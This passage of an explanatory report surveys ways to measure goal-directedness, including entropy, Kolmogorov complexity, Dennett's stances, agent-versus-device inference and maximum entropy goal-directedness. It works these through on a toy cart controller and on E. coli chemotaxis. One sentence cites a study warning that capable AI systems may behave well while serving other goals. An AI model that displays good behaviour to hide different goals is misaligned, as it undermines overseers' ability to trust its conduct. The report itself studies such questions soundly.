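But someone still has to decide which states look the same. If the atoms are numbered from left to right, an observer might compare the odd-numbered atoms with the even-numbered ones instead of the left half with the right. With all the energy on the left, the odd and even groups already have 25 units each, so the entropy is 93.7 bits at both the start and the end. There are good physical reasons to compare the halves, since a thermometer responds to a region and not to every other atom. But those reasons depend on the available instruments,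 which brings the argument closer to Jaynes's view again.

### Fixing the description without an observer

Several proposals try to remove the choice of description by giving a rule for making it.

An agent foundations researcher has suggested that a system is objectively optimised when its Kolmogorov complexity falls. Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a complete record of a state. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water because its atoms are arranged in a regular pattern. This definition needs no probability distribution, since a single state has a complexity.

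The number depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant is negligible for an ice cube, but for a cart with eight positions it could easily exceed the 3 bits in question. The number also depends on which variables someone chooses to record. If the record includes the ten registers, resetting them lowers the complexity by about 10 bits in most runs. Finally, some people want complicated results. Someone who encrypts a file of zeros with a random key gets the result they wanted, but the file's complexity rises by about the length of the key.

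Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use mutual information to find the boundaries of individuals. They wanted a procedure that visitors to another planet could use without knowing what kind of life to expect. They write Sₙ for the state of a candidate system at step n and define its autonomy as I(Sₙ₊₁;Sₙ), the information that its present state gives about its next state. The observer adds variables to the system one at a time and stops when adding more no longer increases this information.

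On the level ring, what this rule includes depends, oddly, on where the observer starts. Suppose the controller has read the position but not yet moved the cart, and the next step is the moment after the move. The cart alone has an autonomy of zero, because it always ends at 3, which leaves nothing to predict. Adding the memory raises the autonomy to 3 bits, since the stored shift carries over to the next step. Adding the ten registers raises it no further, so the rule leaves them out, as it should. But an observer who began with the memory would already have 3 bits, and so would leave out the cart.

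Another kind of padding does inflate the measure. Adding ten coins that lie undisturbed on a shelf, each showing a random side, would add 10 bits of autonomy, because the coins' current sides perfectly predict their future ones. Krakauer and colleagues prove that autonomy never decreases as a system grows. They also measure how much the surroundings add to a prediction of the system's future, but undisturbed coins score perfectly on that measure too. They acknowledge that they haven't shown how to find the best variables, and that the time scale is critical, because the regularities disappear over very short or very long times.

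Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, combines Kolmogorov complexity with experiments on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The method identifies individuals without prescribing their shape. A region's descendants are the later regions from which one can work out most alterations to the original region. Each descendant must also be connected, nearly as small as possible, and locatable by a short program.

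The alterations are essential because two different processes can produce identical runs. Doubrovinski describes two automata in which every cell holds two bits. Both start with the same pattern in the first bits at two separate places, and with zeros in all the second bits. In one automaton nothing moves. In the other, the second bits shift one cell to the right at each step, but because they are all zero, the two runs stay identical for ever. If someone changes the second bits in the left-hand copy of the pattern, the change eventually reaches the right-hand copy only in the automaton whose second bits shift. No measure computed only from the original run can tell the two automata apart, which supports using perturbations from the first step of the assessment onwards.

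Doubrovinski proves that the verdicts stay the same under any computable relabelling of the cells, apart from a constant shift in the thresholds. They can change if whole configurations are recoded arbitrarily, and Doubrovinski argues that no notion of this kind could avoid this, because a single run recoded in that way no longer has any parts. The definition therefore takes the cells as given, and someone still has to choose the programming language and decide how few bits count as few.

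The method also detects something other than steering, because an individual in this sense preserves the effects of a disturbance, whereas a controller removes them. If the method were applied loosely to the level ring, the controller's memory at the end of the run would count as the descendant of the cart at the start.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) proposes choosing the boundary partly by physical cost. The surroundings may affect the system only through variables at the boundary, and the description must preserve the distinctions the system needs for prediction and control. Among the descriptions that meet these requirements, the best one avoids unnecessary cost. Fagan combines these criteria by looking for the boundary and internal variables that maximise two efficiencies, one of which is the goal-directed work done per unit of information irreversibly processed.

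This rule deals well with the registers. Including them raises the information erased in each run from 3 bits to 13 without getting the cart to position 3 any more often, so the efficiency falls to less than a quarter of its previous value. But the efficiency counts only work towards a goal, which Fagan says is specified externally. The rule can therefore help to find the boundary of a system whose goal somebody has already named, but it can't show whether the system has one. The observer also chooses the candidate variables, the scale and the length of time, and Fagan calls identifying the system a fundamental modelling decision. Another problem is that drawing the boundary to exclude much of the erasure seems to raise the efficiency.

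### Relative but not arbitrary

None of these rules removes every choice, so a verdict about goals has to be relative to a description, but an observer still can't reach any verdict they like. On a level ring with no controller, the cart stays where it is. Anything an observer can calculate from its position, such as whether the position is odd or how far it is from 3, has the same value at the end as at the start, so the entropy of every such variable stays the same.

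A controller that always shifts the cart by two places also produces no convergence, because the final positions are still evenly spread, so any variable calculated from them has the same distribution as before. No choice of variables for the cart's position will show convergence in either system, as long as the observer uses the same variables before and after. An observer could find convergence by widening the boundary to include a cup of tea cooling beside the track, but only the tea would be converging.

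Given a description, a range of starting states and a stopping time, it is a matter of fact whether the outcomes converge. Observers with different descriptions can also check each other's results. Someone with the full record of positions can work out what the odd-or-even record will show and explain why it doesn't reveal the backwards motor. The observers' verdicts differ because they asked different questions, and an engineer who needs the cart at 3 has good reason to prefer the full record.

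### Whether purposeful agents exist in themselves

Samengo draws a stronger conclusion, that purposeful agents "do not exist per se" and are mental constructs of observers. She reasons that entropy may fall or stay constant depending on where an observer draws the boundary, and that observers are free to draw it anywhere.

The level ring suggests that this doesn't follow. Including the controller's memory keeps the system's total entropy at 3 bits, but the cart still ends at position 3 from every start, and an observer using the wider boundary can see that it does. Samengo concedes much of this, saying that observers and the world share the credit and that the tree of life develops whether or not anyone interprets it.

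She could reply that nobody disputes the physical events, only whether anything in them singles out one subsystem as an agent. Entropy falls in so many subsystems that the choice seems to be entirely the observer's. But there are so many candidates because she accepts any verified fall in entropy as enough to ascribe a goal, and a stricter standard leaves far fewer. Requiring independent controlling variables rules out the tilted ring, and requiring information about the starting state rules out a mechanism that resets registers. People may disagree about which standard to adopt, but whether the level ring's controller meets a given standard doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching.

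Samengo's conclusion also has trouble accounting for observers. She holds that observing goal-directed behaviour is itself goal-directed, so if purposeful agents existed only as constructs of observers, the first observer would have needed another observer to construct it. One could reply that an observer is basically a physical process that makes predictions, and that such a process can exist without anyone ascribing a goal to it. But then it is hard to see why a process that steers couldn't also exist without anyone ascribing a goal to it. Samengo places the observer of the self in the same brain as the self, and admits that she can't fully explain how the two are related.

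## Checking whether naming a goal improves prediction

An observer who names the goal after seeing what a system does can describe any system as perfectly successful. For example, a rock maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the rock's actual position and 0 to every other position.

A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever a process did only restates the record. Suppose an observer has watched the controller on the level ring bring the cart to position 3 from positions 0, 1, 2 and 6. From the goal "reach position 3", the observer can predict a shift of 6 from position 5, which nobody has tried. A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the controller did in those four runs gives no prediction for position 5.

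Predicting new cases is still not enough to show that a process is goal-directed. An observer who assumes the rock's goal is to stay where it is can correctly predict that it will be there tomorrow. But an observer who knows only that rocks are heavy makes the same prediction, and can also say roughly what will happen if somebody kicks it. The last step of the assessment is therefore to check whether the goal predicts better than a rival account that doesn't name one.

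### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the parts will work as they normally do and ignores what they are made of. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. An observer taking the intentional stance can easily predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick at them, but nobody could predict this by tracing the light from the brick and the signals in the person's nerves.

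In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares the stances using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell becomes on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays the same if exactly two are, and becomes off otherwise. This rule is the grid's entire physics, so predictions from the physical stance are never wrong. Some groups of cells remain recognisable as they change. A five-cell "glider" travels diagonally, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks. An observer can predict what gliders and eaters will do without calculating any cells, although stray debris sometimes makes the prediction wrong.

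In principle, someone could build a computer out of such parts and program it to play chess against itself. One estimate puts the size of a version that can also copy itself at about 10¹³ cells. An observer who knows which cells stand for which moves can predict the computer's behaviour by looking for White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. This prediction may be wrong, because the program may play badly, but it takes vastly less work.

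### When a pattern is real

Dennett holds that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list. His example is a picture of 900 dots that form black and white bars, with some of the dots changed at random. A complete list takes 900 bits. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, listing the errors takes only about 73 bits, plus a few more to describe the bars. If a quarter are wrong, the errors take about 730 bits, so this description is still shorter than the complete list. If half are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing, and no pattern is left.

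The made-up utility function fails this test because writing it down takes as many bits as the record it came from. "Reach position 3" passes, since it replaces a separate shift for each of eight starting positions.

Dennett calls his view mild realism. He thinks that talk of beliefs and desires describes a pattern in behaviour, and that people who bet on this pattern do better than chance, whether or not anything in the brain resembles it. He contrasts this with astrology, where people have made money by selling the patterns but never by betting on them. He places his view between several others. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires are real only if they match structures in the brain. Richard Rorty thought the pattern exists only for the observer, and Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs.

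Two people can make money by using different patterns to predict the same data. One may use a simple pattern and accept many errors, while the other uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer. Dennett thinks that two accounts of a person's beliefs and desires could both predict her behaviour well for years and still disagree about whether she will kill herself. He thinks no deeper fact would settle which account describes her real beliefs. If he is right, predictive success can be evidence that a process has a particular goal without showing that it is the only correct one.

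### The demon that takes weekends off

Samengo describes a similar trade-off between the resources a model needs and its errors. Representing everything that happens in a dog's brain would take far too many resources, so people conclude that the dog wants to bury its bone. They ascribe a purpose only if they see no source for the order, or if the source would take too many resources to represent. This narrows her claim that an observer can ascribe a goal wherever entropy falls. The tilted ring lowers entropy, but the slope is visible and easy to describe, so an observer gains nothing by saying that the cart wants to reach the bottom.

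Her example of a goal that only partly predicts behaviour is the gas sorted by Maxwell's demon. Someone who can't see the demon may say that the gas wants to shrink into the left chamber. If the demon takes weekends off, this model is wrong two days out of seven, and a better model has to distinguish weekdays from weekends.

Dennett's test can measure this in bits. Suppose an observer records each day for 52 weeks whether the gas gathers on the left. Listing the results day by day takes 364 bits. Someone who says the gas always wants to shrink, and treats the failures as random errors, needs about 314 bits to record those errors. Someone who says it wants to shrink on weekdays has no errors to record. Adding "on weekdays" is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 314 bits to state. Samengo warns that ascribing too much agency is also a poor strategy, as when people see a hidden intention behind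 everything.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A device is a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it, with some rate of error. The observer starts with equal confidence in the two kinds of account and applies Bayes' rule:

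P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Here M_d is the probability that the devices assign to the system's recorded actions, averaged over all the devices under consideration. M_g is the same average for the agents. Averaging penalises choosing a goal after seeing the actions, because the successful goal shares the total weight with all the goals that failed.

On the level ring, there are eight possible goals, one for each position, and each goal has exactly one best shift from each start. If all error rates are equally likely beforehand, a goal for which the controller took the best shift in k out of T runs gives the record a probability of

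(1/7)ᵀ⁻ᵏ / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of T. Let the devices be tables with a separate entry for each starting position, so the shift from any new position has a probability of 1/8.

| Runs, each from a new start and ending at 3 | M_g | M_d | Odds in favour of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | Even |
| 2 | 1/21 | 1/64 | 3 to 1 |
| 8 | 1/72 | 1/16,777,216 | 233,000 to 1 |

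A single run supports neither account, as with the car's single trip. Eight runs strongly favour the agent account, because one goal predicts all eight shifts, while the table needs a separate entry fitted for each. If the controller instead shifts the cart by two places from every start, the runs favour the device account by 3.5 to 1, or by about 9,200 to 1 if the device ignores the starting position.

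These odds depend heavily on which devices the observer includes. Suppose the devices are the eight rules "shift by g minus the position", one for each value of g from 0 to 7, with the same allowance for errors. They then make the same predictions as the agents, so the odds stay even however many runs the observer records. A thermostat is a similar case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple, as Orseau and colleagues point out. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current board, but its goal of winning is much simpler to state than its huge list of weights.

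They tested the method on a simulated triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices respond only to the cell in front and the last move, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible fixed rules. The agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon. Converted to bits, the results show how much information each account needs to reproduce the triangle's moves, so the lower number wins:

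| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Follows the walls | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The agent account can therefore predict better than the device account even when the system pursues its goal inefficiently. When the triangle changes balloons, the agent account does better only because the calculation allows the goal to change, with a probability that falls as the run goes on. Without that allowance it takes 133 bits, more than the device account.

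The random moves show a weakness in comparing only two accounts. The method gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device. But a plain list of 100 moves in four directions takes 200 bits, so neither account predicts better than chance. An observer should also check that the better account takes fewer bits than a plain list.

In the ideal version of the method, the devices include every computable rule, and a rule whose shortest program is l bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ. One of these programs is an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device never adds much more than the interpreter's length to the description. This limits how much the agent account can outperform the device account. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time, which greatly weakens this limit.

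### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with random choice instead of with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, takes four steps:

1. Choose which variables to treat as the system's decisions, and a utility function U that it might be pursuing.
2. For every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. These policies represent agents of every degree of competence, and assume nothing else about them.
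3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual decisions.
4. Subtract the score of someone who predicts that every option is equally likely.

For a system that follows the policy π, the formula is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log₂ π′(D | Pa_D) − log₂ (1/|D|) ) ].

The sum runs over the decisions D. Pa_D is what the system can take into account when it makes decision D, and |D| is the number of options. The maximum is over the policies π′ from the second step. The paper uses natural logarithms, but using base 2 instead gives the score in bits.

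When there is only one decision, each π′ makes the probability of an option d in situation s proportional to exp(β × E[U | d, s]). Here β measures how reliably the agent pursues the goal. The agent chooses at random when β is zero and always takes the best option when β is infinite.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best value of β is ln 2, which predicts the correct direction with a probability of 0.8. The score is

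0.8 × log₂ (0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂ (0.2/0.5) = 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit. On the level ring, the working controller scores 3 bits for the goal of reaching position 3. The worn controller, which reaches that position in half the runs, scores 0.60 bits.

MEG lies between zero and the sum of log₂ |D| over all the decisions. A policy that acts at random scores zero, and a uniquely optimal policy scores the maximum. Longer tasks can produce higher scores because they have more decisions, which give more chances to see evidence of a goal. The score is also zero if the decisions can't affect the utility.

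Multiplying all the utilities by the same number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged. Doubling the utilities halves the best value of β, so the policies and their predictions stay the same. If β were fixed at 1, the score would depend on the scale of the utilities, and the mouse that always gets the cheese would score 0.82 bits, or 0.97 if the utilities were doubled to 2 and −2. The multiplier can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores a full bit for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance.

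### When nobody knows the goal

If the utility function is unknown, the observer can choose a class of candidates and take the highest MEG that any of them achieves. For the level ring, suppose the class includes every utility function over the cart's final position. Choosing a shift from a known start means choosing a final position, so the best candidate's predictions match how often the cart ends at each position. The MEG is then 3 bits minus the entropy of the final position. If the starts are evenly spread, this equals the fall in entropy.

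The trivial goal returns if the class also includes utility functions over the shifts themselves. A controller that always shifts the cart by two places would then score the full 3 bits for the goal of shifting by two. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the target variables, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. They say that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell an observer little.

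The measure can also give a positive score to a controller that ignores the cart's position. If the cart always starts at 5 and the controller always shifts it by 6, the score is 3 bits. With evenly spread starts, the same controller scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score describes behaviour only under the conditions tested, so the observer still has to vary the starting states first.

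A cart rolling down a slope can also get the maximum score. On the tilted ring, a cart at any position except the top and bottom could roll either way, and it always rolls down. If an observer treats the direction as a decision, the goal of getting lower predicts it perfectly, and the cart scores 1 bit. MEG gives this score because it compares the goal only with chance. Someone who knows about the slope can predict the direction equally well, and the cart's speed too, so the comparison with a device is still necessary.

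If a decision can affect a later outcome only through a set of intermediate variables, then by this measure the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome, provided the observer allows all utility functions over each. An observer can therefore look for evidence of a distant goal in the system's earlier effects, such as evidence of a goal for next week in its effects on tomorrow.

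### Two experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff along the top row. It loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for reaching the goal and loses 10 for entering the cliff. With a probability of 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further towards the cliff.

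One experiment varied how often the agent acted at random instead of following the best policy. MEG for the true reward was 2.4 nats when the agent acted at random 10 per cent of the time, 0.20 nats at 50 per cent and almost zero at 90 per cent. When the program used a small neural network to find the utility function instead of being given it, the scores at the same three rates were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09 nats.

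The other experiment used policies that were always optimal and made the goal larger, and therefore easier to reach:

| Length of the goal, in squares | MEG for the true reward, in nats | MEG for a utility function found by the program, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The paper reports that the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score does fall over the first three lengths, but it rises at the fourth. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better. With a goal of one square, the program's utility function scores slightly lower than the true reward. This can happen because the search may miss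 the best candidate, so its result is a lower bound.

The drop from 37.8 nats for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one that acts at random a tenth of the time seems too steep for such a small loss of competence. This is probably because MEG models an agent as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The test agent was as likely to act at random beside the cliff as anywhere else, which is very unlikely behaviour for an agent trying not to fall off. The score therefore depends on how the system errs as well as how often.

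### Predictable systems and effective ones

Optimisation power compares outcomes with a baseline over outcomes, whereas MEG compares decisions with random choice, so the two measures can give completely different results. Suppose the level ring's controller always sends the correct command, but the motor works in only one run in a hundred. The cart's average optimisation power is 0.97 bits, barely above the 0.95 bits of a cart that nobody moves. But every command can be predicted from the goal, so the controller's MEG is the full 3 bits.

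Now suppose the motor works and the controller chooses its shifts by rolling an eight-sided die. In one run out of eight, the cart still ends at 3 and scores 3 bits of optimisation power. The controller's MEG is zero, because knowing the goal doesn't help predict the roll.

This advantage over optimisation power requires many runs. With the die, the true MEG is zero, but an observer who estimates it from one run gets 3 bits if the cart ends at 3, and 0.19 bits otherwise because the cart appears to avoid 3. These estimates average 0.54 bits. MacDermott and colleagues describe their estimate from recorded runs as unbiased, but choosing β to fit the same runs biases it upwards. The observer can avoid this by choosing β on one batch of runs and using it to score another.

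Researchers have also tried to separate a language model's goal-directedness from its ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) first measures what a model can do on parts of a task, then compares its performance on the whole task with the best those abilities would allow. Across four tasks, most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed, since they failed to use abilities they had. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because behaving well may also serve other goals.

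### What prediction shows about the inside

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system.

Some of their examples are less of a problem for MEG than for looser definitions. They imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, so its random behaviour is also its best. Because the stone has only one option, its maximum score is log₂ 1, or zero. If there is no cheese, the mouse also scores zero whatever it does, which they take to mean that all its behaviours are equally goal-directed. It seems more natural to say the experiment provides no evidence either way, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret low scores.

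Their point about precision is harder to answer. It repeats Scheffler's problem of several goals, since a mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and there are always finer distinctions to test. Rajcic and Søgaard also note that a mouse may reliably find cheese while looking only for something yellow, so the goal that best predicts its behaviour need not match anything in its head.

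On the level ring, for example, one controller might store the number 3 and subtract the cart's position from it, while another might look up the shift in a table of eight entries, without storing the target anywhere. They behave identically, so every measure in this section gives them the same score. Only inspecting their internals reveals the difference. Changing the stored number retargets the first controller completely, while changing one table entry affects what the second does from only one starting position.

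A measure can be objective about a system's behaviour even if it misses what is inside. Once an observer has stated the goal, the rival account and the runs, anyone can check whether the goal or the rival account predicts the runs better. Dennett goes further and says that a pattern which supports predictions is also a causal power. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning affects the crowd more than changing its typeface, whatever happens in each reader's brain.

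An observer could still cheat by hiding the pattern in the interpretation. Someone might claim that a rock plays chess, using a long list that assigns a chess move to each state of its atoms, but the moves would all come from the list. *Really Real Patterns* (Millhouse, 2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's. An interpretation passes only if a short program can compute it. The rock fails because a program that interpreted its states as chess would have to contain the moves.

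Identifying a goal from a network's internals is also difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. But the experiment only shows that these classifiers couldn't identify the task from the weights. The weights determine everything a network does, so testing each network on examples from both tasks might well have revealed which one it had learned. MacDermott and colleagues hope to combine the two approaches by applying MEG to utility functions that take a network's internal states as input.

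## A full assessment: bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards certain chemicals, called attractants. Movement towards or away from a chemical is called chemotaxis. Biologists have measured how fast the bacterium reaches attractants and how much information it uses, but they did not apply the seven steps to their results. This report does, and it calculates all the optimisation scores from their published figures.

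### Running, tumbling and comparing over time

An *E. coli* cell swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles briefly, and sets off in a new, largely random direction. If the concentration of attractant has been rising, the cell tends to wait longer before its next tumble, so its runs up the gradient last longer than its runs down. The review *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* considers "chemokinesis" a more accurate name than "chemotaxis" because the cell changes only its speed or how often it turns and does not aim at the attractant.

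The cell compares the present concentration with that of the recent past, rather than the concentrations at its two ends. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) explains that the cell is so small that random knocks from the water turn it round before it could reliably measure the difference between its ends.

The memory for this comparison is chemical. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme, CheA, whose activity makes tumbles more likely. When more attractant binds to the receptors, CheA's activity drops in well under a second. Other enzymes then slowly attach methyl groups to the receptors, up to four on each, until the activity returns to normal, a process called adaptation. The methyl groups record the recent concentration, and CheA's activity shows whether the present concentration is above or below it.

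Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues recorded this response in cells stuck to glass (*E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, 2021). When they raised the attractant around each cell from 100 to 110 micromolar, the activity fell and then recovered over about ten seconds. The cells couldn't move and the concentration was the same at both ends of each cell, so a change over time was enough to set off the response.

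### Starting positions and headings

For the first step, the same group tracked swimming cells in a channel 1 millimetre wide between two reservoirs, one with more attractant than the other. Cells were spread evenly through the channel and swam in all directions, so the group did not have to vary the starting states itself. The concentration rose by about 10 per cent across the channel in the shallowest gradient and by 49 per cent in the steepest. The group recorded more than 100,000 seconds of paths for each gradient. The average cell swam at 22.6 micrometres a second and drifted up the gradient at between 0.43 and 1.7 micrometres a second.

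A cell's first heading soon stops mattering, because its velocity loses most of its connection with the earlier velocity in little more than a second. Its first position matters for longer. Suppose someone sealed both ends of the channel and kept the gradient steady. Cells would gather near the high end until their random spreading balanced the drift, with a density proportional to

exp(−vy/D),

where y is the distance from the high end, v is the drift speed, and D measures how quickly the cells spread. The tracking data give D a value of 182 square micrometres a second. In the steepest gradient, about 91 per cent of the cells would end up in the top quarter of the channel, compared with 49 per cent in the shallowest and 25 per cent with no gradient. The entropy of their positions would fall by 1.8 bits and 0.3 bits. These are estimates for an experiment that the group didn't run, but they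 show that the target set has to be a region rather than a point, and that some cells will always be outside it.

Bacteria are ordinarily perturbed as they swim, because tumbles and collisions with water molecules change their heading, yet the drift up the gradient persists. A more deliberate test would move single cells back down the gradient and see whether they climbed again. These experiments did not include that test.

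Bacteria can't climb when there is no gradient, and climbing becomes harder at very high concentrations. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, found that adaptation becomes less precise as the attractant gets more concentrated. Each receptor has a limited number of sites for methyl groups, and once they are full it can't compensate for a further rise. The basin of attraction is therefore limited by concentration as well as by position.

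The second step is to check whether the cells merely settle. The attractant doesn't pull cells toward it the way gravity pulls a cart downhill. A cell can run or tumble whether the concentration is rising or falling, and only the chain of reactions between receptor and motor makes it more likely to keep running when the concentration rises. The process therefore meets Nagel's requirement of independent variables. If that chain worked in reverse, the cell would swim away from the attractant, using the same motors and fuel. But the cell doesn't learn how its surroundings work, so it fails the stricter test for agents, as a thermostat does.

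### Scoring one minute of climbing

Julius Adler's capillary assay is the classic way to compare bacteria with a physical baseline. An experimenter dips a thin tube of attractant into a suspension of bacteria, counts the cells that swim in, and does the same with a tube without attractant. If 1 cell in 100 entered the plain tube, each cell in the attractant tube would score log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and each cell left outside would score nothing. But the count doesn't record where the cells started.

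Mattingly's group also tracked cells in a uniform concentration, which provide a better baseline because they are as likely to move one way as the other. Their figures imply that the displacements of these cells along any chosen direction have a standard deviation of 146 micrometres after a minute. In the steepest gradient, the average cell climbs 103 micrometres in that time. About 24 per cent of the baseline cells would move at least that far in a chosen direction, so climbing 103 micrometres scores 2.1 bits.

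The table gives the average score over all the cells, assuming that their displacements follow a normal distribution and that the gradient shifts this distribution without widening it. It also gives the amount of information that reaches CheA in the same minute, calculated as explained below.

| Steepness, per mm | Drift, in micrometres per second | Cells higher after a minute | Average score in bits | Information received in bits |
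|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.44 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 57% | 1.69 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 64% | 1.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 1.29 | 70% | 2.26 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.72 | 76% | 2.59 | 2.1 |

Cells in the uniform medium average 1.44 bits by chance, so even in the steepest gradient sensing adds 1.15 bits a minute, which is modest for an organism that textbooks present as an expert navigator. The score grows with time, though, because drift adds up faster than random spreading. After ten minutes in an equally steep but longer gradient, a cell that had climbed the average distance would score about 6 bits.

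Mutants are a riskier baseline. To measure how quickly the water turns a cell, the group used a strain that can't tumble because it lacks the protein CheY. These cells don't respond to the attractant, but they also keep their direction about ten times as long as normal cells and spread about three times as far in a minute. Many more of them would end up far along the gradient by chance, so a climb of 103 micrometres would score only 1.3 bits against this baseline. A better baseline would be a mutant that tumbles at the normal rate whatever the concentration.

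### How much information reaches the cell

Mutual information, the measure used to separate blind and sighted policies, gives the wrong answer if an observer applies it directly to a swimming bacterium. The cell's own movement causes the concentration changes it experiences, so even a cell with no working receptors would show mutual information between its swimming and the signal. Mattingly and colleagues dealt with this by counting only the information that flows from the signal to the behaviour, a quantity called transfer entropy.

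They estimated the flow in three parts:

1. They tracked swimming cells in a uniform medium to find how a typical cell's velocity varies. Multiplying the velocity by the steepness of a gradient gives the signal the cell would receive there.
2. They measured how CheA responds to a signal, using 442 cells stuck to glass. Each cell received ten small rises and ten small falls in concentration. Fluorescent labels on two proteins that CheA's activity brings together showed the response.
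3. They measured how much the activity fluctuates when the concentration is constant, in 262 cells.

Fixing the cells in place meant that their own movement no longer created the signal they sensed. The combined measurements gave an information rate of 0.22 bits a second multiplied by the square of the gradient's steepness, measured per millimetre. That is 0.035 bits a second in the steepest gradient. A cell would need about 1 bit a second to know for certain before every tumble whether the concentration was rising, so it swims up the gradient with about a thirtieth of that information.

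The group also proved a limit on how fast any cell that runs and tumbles can climb with a given amount of information:

v/v₀ ≤ F √(ln 2 × I / 12Dᵣ).

Here v is the drift speed, v₀ the swimming speed, I the information in bits per second, and Dᵣ a measure of how quickly the water turns the cell. F depends on the cell's pattern of tumbling and is 0.53 for a typical cell. Because v is proportional to the square root of I, even a little information is useful. With a hundredth of a bit per second, a cell can climb at 6 per cent of its swimming speed, and with a quarter of that information it could still climb at 3 per cent.

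Real cells climbed at 66 per cent of this limit, with an uncertainty of 5 percentage points. Because of the square root, a cell that used its information perfectly would need only about 44 per cent as much to climb equally fast. An observer who saw only the swimming in the steepest gradient could therefore infer that the cell received at least 0.015 bits a second, less than half the true figure. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem allows the same kind of inference, but it is hard to apply here because it requires the blind term for a swimming bacterium, which these studies don't provide.

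In the shallowest gradient, sensing raises the average score by 0.24 bits a minute while only 0.13 bits of information reach CheA. This doesn't violate the theorem, which limits the fall in entropy rather than optimisation power. A slight drift barely changes the distribution of final positions, whose KL divergence from the baseline is only 0.02 bits, but it moves the average cell past a noticeable share of its competitors. At low levels of information, the score is proportional to the gradient's steepness and the information to the steepness squared, so the score per bit grows without limit as gradients get shallower.

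### What keeps the cell from learning more

We might expect a cell that uses its information so well to collect as much of it as physics allows. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell worked out how accurately a cell could measure a concentration if the random arrival of molecules were the only source of error. They argued that bacteria come close to this limit, and most of the field accepted their argument for nearly fifty years.

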